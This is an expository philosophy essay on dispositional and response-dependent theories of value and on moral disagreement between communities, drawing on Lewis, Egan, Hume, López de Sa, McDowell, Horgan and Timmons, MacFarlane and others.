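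Under "most", the practice is good and the three are wrong to deny it, although they know all the facts and have reflected as well as anyone can. Its goodness does not motivate them, since they would not value it even in ideal conditions. The verdict also depends on who lives there. If 94 newcomers arrived who did not value keeping such promises, exactly half of the 194 inhabitants would value it. The practice would then stop being good, even though nobody had changed their mind. If the standard were nine-tenths instead of a bare majority, eight such newcomers would be enough.

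If "we" means "those like me", an islander can be wrong about these promises only by misjudging his own dispositions. The three have no reason to reconsider when they find they are outnumbered. One of them might say "we would not value that" and mean three people, while his neighbour says "we would" and means ninety-seven. If only one person had valued such promises, he would have been equally right to call keeping them good.

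### Egan's dilemma

Egan turns the problem into a dilemma for dispositional theories in general. As Marques reports his argument, it is not clear that everybody would desire to desire the same things, even under the same conditions of full imaginative acquaintance. If "we" means everybody, perhaps nothing produces the response in everyone, and then there are no values. If "we" means a narrower group, there is only value for humans and value for Martians, or value for us and value for them. Different people would then use the word "value" for different properties, and they would have no common subject to discuss.

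In a wide group, ordinary differences between people can be enough to make nothing good under "all", even if nobody is as eccentric as the spoon collector. Suppose every candidate for being good has three dissenters on the island, but a different three each time. One islander might be indifferent to promises to the dead, another to beauty and a third to knowledge, while each shares nearly all the values of the others.

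When the group is narrow, how bad the result is depends on the subject matter. Egan says that relational views in general easily allow people to be mostly right without making them automatically right. The drawback, as with indexical relativism, is that people who seem to disagree do not contradict each other. Often this is harmless. Marques and García-Carpintero mention a man who watches his cat enjoying its dinner and says that the cat food must be tasty. He is not contradicting anyone who finds it revolting, and he may find it revolting himself. But Egan thinks that when one person calls something a value and another denies it, "our difference should count as a disagreement". If he is right, an account on which the Ridge and the Valley merely describe two different properties fails to capture their disagreement.

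Lewis's conditional relativism still faces the dilemma, and which side applies depends on whether people in fact converge. If they do, there is a single set of values and no problem. If they don't, speakers avoid concluding that nothing is valuable by retreating to groups small enough to agree, and value fragments. Egan's solution keeps a dispositional theory but changes the account of what someone thinks when he thinks that something is valuable.

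Convergence might also be partial. The Ridge and the Valley differ about insults but may agree that it is good to feed one's children and bad to betray a friend. A theory could then recognise common values where the two communities agree, and treat only the questions on which they differ as relative or as having no answer.

### Hume's judges and the overlap

Hume's theory of taste works in roughly this way. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, describes the tension Hume was trying to resolve. Hume wrote that beauty exists only in the mind and that "each mind perceives a different beauty". But he also thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as saying a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

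Hume restricted the group to competent judges. A true judge has a delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. They may come from any country or period, but most people do not qualify. None of the five qualities obviously guarantees that two people who have them will like the same poem, so we would have to find out whether the judges agree.

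In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume allows that good judges may differ blamelessly because of their temperaments or the customs of their time and country. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he need not have been mistaken at any of these ages. So Hume's standard is incomplete. It ranks Milton above Ogilby, where all the judges agree, but does not rank Ovid against Tacitus.

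He is less tolerant about morals. He thinks a poem has a real defect if it presents vicious conduct without condemning it, even if the poet's own age admired such conduct. He would probably have held one community at fault for the difference between the Ridge and the Valley, but he would have needed something other than the judges' agreement to show which one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applied the idea of an overlap to what a very powerful AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that it should act on what human beings would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes cohere. He required strong agreement among many people, but not unanimity.

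An overlap is useful to two communities that want to act together, because they can limit themselves to projects they both support. It is less useful to a person who has just been insulted and must either retaliate or let it pass, because neither response falls within the overlap.

People can make an overlap look larger by describing it more abstractly. Everyone in both communities might value self-respect, but Ridge people would think it calls for answering an insult with a blow, and Valley people would think it calls for restraint. Sharing the value does not settle how to respond to the insult.

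## Tying value to us as we actually are

Lewis's fifth question was whether being valuable and being what we would value go together necessarily, or only as things happen to be. *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (Koons 2003) quotes his worry that we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". Lewis thought it seemed wrong to say that these things would then have been values. Koons suspects that, on theories like Lewis's, kicking dogs could also have been morally required.

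*Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) similarly points out that slavery would still be immoral if everyone came to believe it acceptable. Lewis's formula can handle this case if these people are ignorant or have never thought hard about slavery, because they are not in ideal conditions. The case is harder for the formula if they would still accept slavery after perfect reflection.

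The usual remedy is to rigidify the formula, which means tying it to the responses we have in the actual world. The word "actually" can do this. In "if petrol cost twice as much, people would drive less than they actually do", most of the sentence is about an imaginary situation, but "actually" takes us back to the real one. López de Sa gives both versions of a formula adapted from Lewis:

*Flexible: x is good if and only if we would value x under suitable conditions for reflection.*

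*Rigid: x is good if and only if we, as we actually are, would value x under the conditions for reflection that are actually suitable.*

Suppose that, on reflection, all of us would value kindness to animals and none of us would value cruelty to them. In another possible world, humans evolved differently and would value cruelty to animals however well they reflected.

| World | What people there would value on reflection | Is cruelty good there on the flexible account? | Is cruelty good there on the rigid account? |
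|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Kindness to animals | No | No |
| Changed world | Cruelty to animals | Yes | No |

On the rigid account, cruelty is no better in the changed world than it is here, because only our responses count.

"Actually" picks out a world but not a date. If our dispositions will change next Tuesday, "as we actually are" leaves it unclear whether the old or the new ones matter. Vallentyne has a stricter definition, on which an account is rigid only if it uses the same responses and conditions for every action, whatever the action's time, world and agent. To rule out variation over time, the formula would have to refer to us as we actually are *now*.

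Rigidifying also doesn't guarantee that cruelty is bad, because we could be wrong about ourselves. If psychologists discovered that we, as we actually are, would value cruelty once we were fully informed and had imagined it vividly, cruelty would be good on both the rigid and non-rigid accounts. On the rigid account, it would be good in every other world too. So the rigid account rules out that cruelty would have been good if we had been different, but not that it will turn out to be good because of what we are already like, and many people would want to rule out both.

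Philosophers disagree about which version Lewis held. Vallentyne lists him among the defenders of rigid accounts, while López de Sa credits him with the main ideas of a flexible one.

### The Simpsons test

López de Sa tests whether a word is flexible. He assumes that both formulas are true of the actual world and that we can know this without investigation. But if our dispositions could have been different, the formulas cannot both be true of every possible world. If goodness is flexible, the flexible formula is necessarily true and the rigid one only contingently true, and if goodness is what he calls a "real" property, the reverse holds. To find out which it is, we describe, without using the word, a world where people respond differently, and then ask whether the word applies there.

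López de Sa's easy case is "funny". He thinks *The Simpsons* is very funny, and he considers a world where the episodes are the same but our sense of humour has changed so much that they would not amuse us even if we paid close attention. He agrees with Gerald Lang that we would not take seriously the suggestion that the programme is funny there. Under the rigid formula, it would be funny there, because it amuses us as we actually are. The formula is therefore false of that world, and being funny is flexible. He says the same about being tasty, comfortable or fashionable. This does not reduce being funny to getting a laugh, since a funny programme may fail to amuse us on a bad day.

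For "good", he returns to the lie that Santi told him. On reflection he would value this lie, but he might have been so strict about lying that no amount of reflection would have brought him to value it. His intuition is that the lie would not have been good in that case, so "good" is flexible as well. He admits that other people report the opposite intuition and that he has no argument to refute them.

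The example makes flexibility look easy to accept, because whether a lie to López de Sa was a good thing might well depend on what López de Sa cares about. Vallentyne uses the example of torture for fun, and finds it crazy to suppose that it would be permissible wherever people approved of it. Most readers will probably agree with both philosophers about their examples. But the flexible formula has no exception for serious matters, so anyone who accepts it because of the lie must also accept its result for torture.

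López de Sa also appeals to explanation. Perhaps we are disposed to be amused by certain things because they make us expect a connection between ideas that we know are unconnected. It would be odd to add that we are disposed to be amused by them because they are funny. He thinks that goodness likewise does not help explain why we are disposed to value what we do, and this is what we should expect of a flexible property.

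Nicholas Sturgeon's work seems to point the other way. In an example he takes from Gilbert Harman, someone sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks it is wrong. Sturgeon argues that the wrongness helps to explain the thought, because if the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something different, and the observer might not have reacted as she did. López de Sa points out that this assumes an act cannot differ in wrongness without differing in its other features. On a flexible account it can, because the same act might not have been wrong if people's dispositions had been different. Sturgeon's argument works if wrongness is a real property, but the argument doesn't show that wrongness is one.

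### Whether a rigid account is still response-dependent

Vallentyne objects that the rigid account avoids the result about torture but makes wrongness independent of responses. Suppose that we, as we actually are, would disapprove of an action on reflection exactly when it fails to maximise happiness. On the rigid account, our actual responses determine what is wrong in every world, so an action in the changed world is wrong if it fails to maximise happiness, whatever people there think of it. In every possible world, then, an action is wrong exactly when it fails to maximise happiness, and Vallentyne concludes that being wrong and failing to maximise happiness are the same property. An action can have that property whether or not anyone is disposed to disapprove of it.

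He compares this with water. We might pick out water as the clear stuff we drink and find in our rivers, but the stuff we pick out is H2O. If the rivers had contained something else, it would not have been water. Drinking and rivers helped to give the word its meaning, but they are not part of what water is. Similarly, disapproval may lead us to the property we call wrongness without being part of it.

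The argument depends on some assumptions about properties. We probably disapprove of actions for many reasons, such as deception, broken agreements and pain. Vallentyne counts any list of features joined by "or" as a single property, so there is always one property that draws our disapproval. He also assumes that properties which go together in every possible world are identical. He acknowledges that on a finer way of counting, even being green and heavy is a different property from being heavy and green. López de Sa's account allows a similar distinction. Two philosophers might agree that the rigid formula for red is true in every possible world, while only one thinks it is true because of what redness is.

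Vallentyne's conclusion is therefore less secure than it first appears, but it does show how little our responses contribute. Once we have the list of features, we can work out what is wrong in any world without asking how anyone there would respond. Our responses still explain why deception and pain are on the same list, and this may be enough for a philosopher like Prinz, who thinks wrong acts have nothing in common except our disapproval. Vallentyne himself thinks rigid accounts are useful as theories of moral language, because they explain why one objective property rather than another deserves the name "wrongness". This will disappoint anyone who hoped to show that value itself depends on us.

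### Whether the link with motivation survives

Response-dependence appealed to philosophers partly because it connected value with motivation. J. L. Mackie had argued that objective values would be very strange, since they would need "to-be-pursuedness" built into them. John McDowell replied in 1985 that values could be real in the way colours are, without being independent of human sensibility. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds two ways to interpret this reply. On one, values are real but McDowell has no adequate answer to Mackie, and on the other, he answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt.

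López de Sa formulates the link between value and desire as the claim that, necessarily, if something is good, we would desire it under appropriate reflective conditions, leaving aside weakness of will. Suppose people's dispositions changed so that they would not desire kindness to animals however long they reflected. On the rigid account, which ties value to our actual dispositions, kindness to animals would still be good, so the link is not necessary. On the flexible account, the link is necessary because what is good changes along with people's dispositions. It seems that values can't both stay the same when we change and necessarily motivate us on reflection.

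McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, denies that the changed world is a counterexample. He reads Mackie as attacking the idea that a value would motivate anyone who *recognised* it. Nobody needs to defend the "crazy idea" that values would also affect the desires of people blind to them. "We, as we are" must therefore include our capacity to recognise value. If people in the changed world lack this capacity, reflection will not help them, just as thinking harder will not help a person who cannot see colours.

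McDowell concludes that if the account of value mentions us as we actually are, the statement about motivation should too. The statement then becomes the claim that, necessarily, if something is good, we, as we actually are, would desire it under suitable conditions. People in the changed world are not as we actually are, so their indifference to kindness does not count against this claim. We are responsive to value only contingently, but McDowell sees no threat in this. Our eyes are also only contingently sensitive to differences in the wavelength of light, and nobody concludes from this that colours are unreal. He adds that "as we are" must not imply that our present values are all correct, because our idea of what is valuable is still "a work in progress".

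This is a good reply for McDowell, who holds that valuable things *merit* our responses rather than merely produce them, so he can say that people in the changed world are missing something. Lewis could not say this so easily. On his theory, facts about value are facts about our dispositions, and people in the changed world may know all about our dispositions but not share them. They could just as fairly say that we are blind to the value of cruelty. So if a theorist like Lewis rigidifies his formula, López de Sa's objection stands, and people can be fully informed, perfectly reflective and unmoved by what is good.

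How much this matters depends on how strong a link we wanted between value and our responses. López de Sa finds it "simply not credible" that something good would leave us cold even on ideal reflection. But he concedes that this intuition is not independent of the ones about Santi's lie. Anyone who thinks kindness would still be good in the changed world has already accepted that something good could leave the people there cold.

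### The other community can rigidify too

Rigidifying deals with people in other possible worlds, but the Ridge and the Valley are in the same world. When a Ridge woman says "we, as we actually are", she refers to Ridge people and their actual dispositions, while a Valley man who uses the same words refers to Valley people and theirs. She can truly say that retaliation is good and would have been good even if Ridge people had been gentler, and he can truly say that it is not good and would not have been good even if Valley people had been more warlike. Rigidifying keeps each group's standard fixed across possible worlds, but the two standards still differ.

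Vallentyne notes that on accounts of this kind, "wrong" works like "I" or "now". Each use refers to the speaker's own responses, so what she claims by saying "abortion is wrong" depends on when and in which world she says it. He mentions, but does not pursue, a possible way out, which is to let the responses of the people who first used the word determine what it refers to ever after. If the Ridge and the Valley inherited "good" from the same ancestors, they would then mean the same thing by it. But it is hard to see why the ancestors' dispositions should settle what their descendants ought to do about insults. And a community that had invented its own word would still have its own standard.

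One could let "we" include both communities as they actually are. They would then share a standard, but neither retaliating nor letting the insult pass would be good. The result is the same without rigidifying. Rigidifying only fixes the dispositions of whatever group we have chosen, so it does not help us choose the group.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this kind of difference into an argument about meaning. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the stuff people there drink and call "water" is not H2O but a different chemical, XYZ. If someone from Earth says "water is H2O" and someone from Twin Earth says "water is not H2O", they are both right, because they use "water" to refer to different things. Once they learn some chemistry, they will see that they never disagreed.

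Horgan and Timmons's original target was Richard Boyd, who thinks that moral words refer in much the same way as "water". For him, "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of the word. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates it. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a typical version, in which the property on Earth is maximising net happiness and the property on Moral Twin Earth is passing Kant's test of the categorical imperative. Like us, people there use "good" to choose what to do, but they ignore options that they could not will as a universal law and resent anyone who takes them.

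Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor, and that this would maximise happiness. Someone from Earth calls the killing good, and someone from Moral Twin Earth is horrified and says it is not good. On Boyd's theory their words refer to different properties, so they do not contradict each other, just as the two speakers did not when they talked about water. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because we would translate the Twin Earth speaker's word as "good" and take ourselves to be arguing with her.

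Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, give a version closer to the question of ideal reflection. They suppose for the sake of argument, though they do not believe it "for a moment", that all human beings would accept the same consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results, if they reached wide reflective equilibrium. Martians would also converge on a single theory, but a deontological one, which includes duties that good results do not override. If the two species met, traded and learned each other's languages, Horgan and Timmons think they would surely debate moral questions. A theory on which they cannot really disagree is "chauvinistic", because it ties the meaning of moral words too closely to one group's standards.

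Actual people may disagree about value even after ideal reflection. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam on a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible and that even public schools were wrong. Putnam thought Nozick's premises were counterintuitive and poorly supported. Both men were very sophisticated philosophers with access to the same facts. Horgan and Timmons admit that it is hard to prove either was in reflective equilibrium, but they think it unlikely that more coherence would have brought the two to agree. If "impermissible" took its meaning from each man's own ideal standards, Putnam and Nozick would have been talking about different things.

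Holland (2001), in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, directs the argument at response-dependent accounts. If "good" on each planet refers to what its inhabitants, as they actually are, would value on reflection, then the two words refer to different properties, and the apparent dispute about the surgeon disappears. A flexible account has the same problem as long as each speaker's "we" still refers to her own people.

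Moral words could instead take their meaning only from principles that both sides accept, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong and that right actions contribute in some way to human flourishing. Humans and Martians, or Putnam and Nozick, would then be talking about the same thing. But Horgan and Timmons argue that such principles are too weak to determine which acts are right. The shared meaning would not settle whether the surgeon may kill the visitor.

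### Replies to the argument

Some replies concern what "good" refers to. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) proposes that there are moral kinds, by analogy with natural kinds like water and gold. If people on both planets are talking about the same moral kind, those on one planet may be mistaken about it. This could restore the disagreement, but only if something other than each planet's responses determines which kind the word refers to. A response-dependent theorist would have to give up the central part of their view to use this reply.

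In *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Freiman counts dispositional theories among the argument's targets and answers it by making goodness relative to a thing's kind. What is good for a human being is plausibly not good for a Martian, and the two species could agree about this. The proposal is less useful for the Ridge and the Valley, or for Putnam and Nozick, since all of them are human beings.

*Problems for moral twin earth arguments* argues that Holland's version works only against direct accounts, which define moral value itself by people's responses. An indirect account might define harm and benefit by people's responses, then explain morality in terms of harm and benefit. People's responses to pain and injury are probably more uniform than their moral opinions, so the two communities might share an idea of harm. Ridge and Valley people can agree that a blow harms the person struck, but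 this doesn't settle their disagreement about whether an insult justifies it.

Other philosophers doubt the intuition that the two planets disagree. Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, stresses how heavily the argument relies on it and on the comparison with Putnam's case of water. Jorn Sonderholm has tried to debunk the intuition, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, have defended it against him. The moral case does seem to differ from Putnam's. People stop arguing about water when they learn that their words refer to different chemicals. But if the visitor from Moral Twin Earth learned that "good" on Earth refers to maximising happiness, she would be no less horrified by what the surgeon proposed to do.

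But her horror does not show that the two words mean the same thing. She might object to the killing itself and not care what we call it. David Merli suggests that the two sides disagree about what to do, even if their sentences do not contradict each other. *On Two Responses to Moral Twin Earth* argues that this does not rescue moral realists. In *Moral Kombat*, however, Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for analytic naturalism, the view that moral words can be defined in naturalistic terms, as Lewis tried to do for "value".

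One can also accept that the two planets do not disagree but deny that this matters. Timothy Williamson argued in 2025 that a lack of disagreement between such groups does not threaten mind-independent moral truths. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) replies that a practical problem remains. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know everything about what is good and what is "good" in the local sense, and still have to decide which to be guided by. The woman who grew up in the Valley and married into a Ridge family is in this position. She may know exactly what each community, as it actually is, would value on reflection, and still have to decide whether to hit a man who insults her at dinner.

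## What two groups disagree about when their ideal responses differ

Suppose she does not hit him. Afterwards her Ridge mother-in-law says hitting him would have been good, and her Valley brother says it would not. Both know all the relevant facts and have reflected as well as anyone can, and neither will change their mind. They seem to be arguing about something, but if goodness depends on people's responses, it is hard to say what, because they already agree about how Ridge people and Valley people would each respond on reflection.

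### "Good" as a word like "I"

On the indexical view, "good" refers to different things when different people use it, as indexicals like "I" and "here" do. Dreier explains this with David Kaplan's distinction between a word's character and its content. The character of "I" is the rule, known to every competent speaker, that it refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is the particular person it refers to on a given occasion. The rule for "good" might be that it refers to whatever people like the speaker would value on reflection. If so, the mother-in-law has claimed that Ridge people would value hitting the man, the brother has denied that Valley people would, and both are right.

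Dreier objects that this view leaves no disagreement between the two groups. He takes it as a datum that two people disagree when one says that withdrawing from Iraq is wrong and the other says that it is not. Ordinary indexicals such as "here" work differently. In his example, he phones his wife to ask where her tax form is. She says "It's not here", and he concludes "It must be here". He cannot report this by saying "I think the form is here and she thinks it is not here", because they agree about where it is. But the mother-in-law can say "I think it would have been good, and he thinks it wouldn't". If "good" worked like "here", she would be attributing to the brother a false belief about Ridge people, which he does not have.

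On this view, the mother-in-law has almost nothing to persuade the brother of. She could correct him if he were wrong about what Valley people would value, but he is not. She might convert him to the Ridge outlook, and he would then start calling retaliation good, but his earlier denial would still be true because it was about people like him as he was then. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, points out that this is awkward for relativists, who often motivate their view by appealing to apparent disagreements between communities.

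Dreier's piece of data may be less firm than he assumes. *Disagreement about Taste* reports experiments in which Sarkissian and colleagues told university students in the United States and Singapore about two people who judged an act differently, such as stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife. The students rated how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.5 when both people belonged to the same Western culture, 4.4 when one came from an Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, and 3.2 when one was an extraterrestrial who cared only about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Marques and García-Carpintero doubt that the results show much about what moral words mean. The students may have picked up relativist ideas, just as physics students learn that two observers can differ about whether events are simultaneous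 without either being wrong.

One could also think that two people can disagree without either being wrong. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* defines such a disagreement as one in which neither thinker has made a mistake and giving up the belief would not be an improvement for either. The indexical view easily explains why neither speaker is at fault, but it leaves out the disagreement, which the other theories are meant to restore.

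### Presupposing that we are alike

Two people in different rooms can disagree about whether the keys are "here" if they both mean the house. López de Sa proposes something similar for value. He thinks a speaker who calls something good presupposes that the people in the conversation are alike in what they would value on reflection. To presuppose something is to take it for granted rather than assert it, as someone who says "it was not John who infected the computer" takes for granted that somebody infected it.

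The mother-in-law is still claiming that people like her would value the blow. But if she and the brother are alike, "people like me" covers the same people for both of them, so only one of them can be right. Trying to persuade each other then makes sense as a way to work out together what they would all value. If they are not alike, the conversation rests on a false presupposition, and we hear a disagreement because there would have been one if they were alike.

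Carl Baker argues in *Indexical contextualism and the challenges from disagreement* that this does not explain all the evidence. One of his objections is that the supposed presupposition fails the usual tests. A listener can interrupt the remark about John with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that someone infected the computer", but it would be odd to interrupt a restaurant critic with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that we shared standards of taste". Marques and García-Carpintero reply that people might find this odd only because they do not realise that words like "tasty" depend on standards.

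Marques illustrates a more serious objection to López de Sa's proposal with two conversations. In the first, Mary has won a million dollars in a lottery. Didi calls her rich, and Naomi, for whom a million is not much, says she is not. Once they notice that they have different standards, Didi can say that Mary is rich by hers, and they have nothing left to argue about. In the second, two excellent cooks discuss cow's tongue, which Clarissa finds disgusting and Jennifer finds delicious. They may know exactly how their palates differ and accept that "disgusting" and "delicious" depend on a standard, and still seem to disagree. The speakers in both conversations know that they are not alike, so López de Sa's proposal cannot explain why only one of the disagreements survives.

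The argument after dinner, like the one about cow's tongue, continues even though nobody presupposes that the two sides are alike. Everyone at the table knows that the Ridge and the Valley differ. According to Marques and García-Carpintero, López de Sa accepts that a disagreement of this kind remains, and says that he meant to explain only why people can express disagreement in the form "it is" and "no, it isn't". That limit is reasonable, but it leaves the disagreement between the two communities unexplained. Justina Berškytė rejects both the plain indexical view and the version with presuppositions as accounts of personal taste.

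### Ascribing a disposition to oneself

Egan gives a different account of what the speakers believe, which relies on *de se* beliefs, a special kind of belief about oneself. In an example of John Perry's, a shopper is walking around a supermarket with a leaking bag of sugar. He could believe that some customer had a leaking bag and do nothing about his own. When he realises that *he* is that customer, he stops and fixes it. Like the "you are here" arrow on a map, his new belief adds no information about the shop except which person in it he is.

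Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats judgements of value as beliefs of this kind. To judge that something is valuable is to ascribe to oneself the property of being disposed to value it. We can write the content as a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world *w* and a person *i* in it:

*Retaliation is good = the set of pairs (w, i) such that, in w, i is disposed to value retaliation under ideal conditions.*

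The mother-in-law and the brother live in the same world, but only the pair containing her is in this set, so she is right to accept the content and he is right to reject it. On the indexical view, he could agree with everything she said, because he knows that Ridge people would value the blow. On Egan's view, he would be wrong about himself if he accepted her judgement. Egan's view also avoids having to choose between saying that there are no values and saying that each group is discussing a different subject, because everyone who discusses what is good considers the same contents.

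Egan gives a parallel account of conversation, on which someone who sincerely accepts "Vegemite is tasty" ascribes to himself a disposition to enjoy Vegemite. Persuasion would then aim to get the listener to recognise that disposition in himself. This makes sense in an ordinary argument, where the mother-in-law might describe the shame of backing down so vividly that the brother realised he too would value hitting back. In this case, however, he has already imagined all this and would still not value hitting back. If she persuaded him to accept her judgement, she would be giving him a false belief about himself, so she can honestly try only to change his dispositions.

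Dreier doubts that Egan has recovered the disagreement, and argues from one of Egan's own examples. If Egan is in Canberra, he should accept the thought that Sydney is nearby, and someone in Boston should reject it. This thought also has a *de se* content, but the two obviously do not disagree. So one person accepting a *de se* content that another rejects is not enough for disagreement. One could reply that people can talk each other into sharing an attitude but not into sharing a location. This seems right, but it explains the disagreement by what we want from one another rather than by *de se* contents.

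### Truth that varies with the assessor

John MacFarlane leaves the content of the claim as plain as it looks. "Retaliation is good" mentions no group and ascribes nothing to the speaker, and the mother-in-law asserts exactly what the brother denies. What varies is whether it is true:

*A claim made in context U is true as assessed from context A if and only if it holds in the world of U by the standards of the assessor in A.*

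On MacFarlane's view, the mother-in-law's claim is true as she assesses it and false as the brother assesses it, so he should say that she has not spoken truly. On a more moderate relativism, the speaker's own standards determine whether the claim is true, so the brother would have to admit that she had spoken truly.

As Egan explains, the theory is designed to give rules for making and retracting claims. People should assert only what is true as assessed from their current standpoint, and should retract an earlier claim if it is false as assessed from their standpoint now. Suppose the woman from the Valley called retaliation good when she first married, and would have valued it on reflection then, but would not value it now. On the indexical view, what she said is still true, because it was about what people like her would have valued at the time. On MacFarlane's view, she was right to say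 it but must now retract it. Marques and García-Carpintero deny that sensible people have any such obligation. They are probably right about taste, since a man who no longer likes liquorice need not retract his earlier claim that it was delicious. But people who come to reject duelling usually do say that they used to be wrong about it, so the retraction rule fits moral claims better than claims about taste.

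Both speakers follow the rule for assertion, but anyone who assesses their claims does so by some standard, and by that standard at most one of the claims is true. So the mother-in-law does not have to say that the brother's view is as good as hers. Pérez Navarro (2022) argues in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?* that relativists should deny that any point of view is privileged, and that this denial conflicts with calling all points of view equally valid.

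MacFarlane agrees with Dreier that accepting and rejecting the same content is not enough for disagreement. If one person accepts at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and another rejects it at three, both may be right. MacFarlane therefore adds that the acceptance and the rejection must not both be accurate as assessed from a single context. Dreier answers that we could define accuracy in this way for almost anything. We could play a game in which a person with a headache may say "it is throbby in here", and anyone without one may challenge him. The players would not be disagreeing, because one has a headache, the other does not, and both know it.

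MacFarlane needs to explain why we have such a practice with "funny" or "good" but not with headaches. He suggests that controversy is uncomfortable, which encourages people to bring their attitudes into line, so persuasion aims at coordination. Dreier thinks this reverses the order of explanation, because the brother will feel challenged by the mother-in-law's attitude only if he already regards it as disagreeing with his own.

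### Wright's doubts about relative truth

Wright objects instead that relative truth is unnecessary. In *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (Wright 2021), he argues that a claim like the mother-in-law's does not represent any state of affairs. It cannot represent an ordinary fact about blows and feuds, since MacFarlane holds that the facts do not settle whether the claim is true until we add a standard. It also cannot represent the fact that the blow is good by Ridge standards, because the brother accepts that fact and still rejects her claim.

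A relativist might answer that representation can depend on one's point of view. A line drawing of a hand with its thumb on the right depicts a left hand if we are looking at the knuckles, and a right hand if we are looking at the palm. But as Wright replies, changing the point of view changes what the drawing represents about the hand. MacFarlane's theory, however, requires a claim that stays the same while its truth changes.

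If moral claims do not represent facts, we can already reject objective moral facts. We can keep the thin notion of truth that Wright prefers for matters of taste, and adding relativity achieves nothing. Someone who wants value judgements to represent facts could instead suppose that the Ridge and the Valley each have their own world of values, an idea Wright takes from Carol Rovane. The two speakers would then be describing different worlds, and would no more disagree than two people who say it is raining in Edinburgh and dry in Timbuktu.

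Wright still has to explain why anyone says "this is fun" and not just "I am enjoying this". He answers that we enjoy many things more in company, share many reactions, and can train the ones we do not share, so it is useful to be able to present a reaction as one for others to join in. He adds that we withdraw such claims when something more important overrides them. For example, the comic magician Tommy Cooper's slide down the stage curtain was not funny, although most of the audience laughed until they realised that he was having a fatal heart attack.

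This account of "fun" and "funny" is convincing, and Wright is careful not to claim that it extends to morals. The Cooper case suggests why it might not. We can appeal to moral standards to overrule our amusement, but the Ridge and the Valley disagree about the moral standards themselves.

### Conflicting attitudes

The competing theories are formally similar. Dreier points out that the indexical theorist gives "retaliation is good" a rule that takes a moral outlook and returns an ordinary claim about the world. Egan and MacFarlane give it a content whose truth depends on an outlook as well as on the facts. Both the rule and the content are functions from outlooks to claims, and the theories differ over whether the function itself is what the speaker says. It would be surprising if that difference determined whether two people disagree. Stojanovic (2017) also concludes that choosing between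 these theories is largely separate from explaining disagreement.

Nearly all of them can use an older explanation. C. L. Stevenson held that people can disagree in attitude without contradicting each other, as when one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. Expressivists think moral disagreement is basically of this kind. On their view, the mother-in-law expresses approval or a plan when she calls the blow good, and doesn't describe anything. So there is no described fact for both speakers to be right about, and to call one of them right is to take her side. An indexical theorist can accept part of this. Marques holds that speakers describe what people like them are disposed to value and normally express an attitude as well, so both descriptions can be true while the attitudes conflict. On either view, persuasion aims to change what the other person favours.

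But people can have different attitudes without being in conflict. Marques and García-Carpintero borrow a test from Lewis, on which two desires conflict if they cannot both be satisfied in the same world. By this test, two people who both want the last piece of cake are in conflict, but two critics who prefer different restaurants are not, since each can eat at his favourite. To explain why the critics still seem to disagree, Marques and García-Carpintero suggest that one also wants them both to prefer Noma, while the other wants them both to prefer Mugaritz, and those desires cannot both be satisfied.

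To show that people do think this way, they cite a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose A or B. They get €100 each if both choose A, €10 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly everyone can see that they should choose A. Standard decision theory does not explain why, because B is the best choice for a player who expects the other to choose B. A player who asks "what should *we* do?" can easily settle on A, because both players get the most if both choose it.

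The mother-in-law and the brother belong to one family and may well want it to handle insults in a single way. Ridge and Valley people who never meet have less need to agree. Marques conjectures that we hear a conflict even between strangers because our emotional responses evolved to help groups coordinate. If so, we might hear a conflict where there is nothing to coordinate, and the impression of disagreement would be poor evidence that the two sides actually disagree.

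Dreier also shows that disagreement and practical conflict can each occur without the other. Suppose two people with headaches have one dose of painkiller between them. One thinks that people ought to put up with pain, and the other thinks that they ought to take medicine. Their disagreement suits them both. If they agreed that each should try to get the medicine, they would come into conflict over it.

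He tentatively suggests that two attitudes disagree if nobody could coherently hold both, as with preferring A to B and preferring B to A. This helps with another guest, who thinks that hitting the man and letting the insult pass would have been equally acceptable. This guest seems to disagree with both of the others, but he plans neither to hit nor to refrain, and the same is true of a guest who has never thought about it. If judgements express preferences, the first guest's indifference is a settled attitude and the second guest's lack of a view is not. However, someone who prefers soup would also disagree with someone who prefers salad by this test, and most people did not want to count that as disagreement.

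### Velleman's defence of relativism

All these proposals treat the loss of a common claim as a problem to solve or make up for, but David Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* accepts the loss. He compares "wrong" with "tall". A man can be tall for an Mbuti and not tall for a Kikuyu, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. If Kikuyu people say that there is nothing wrong with female circumcision, and Mbuti people say that there is, both may be speaking the truth. They have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women, but there is no claim whose truth they dispute.

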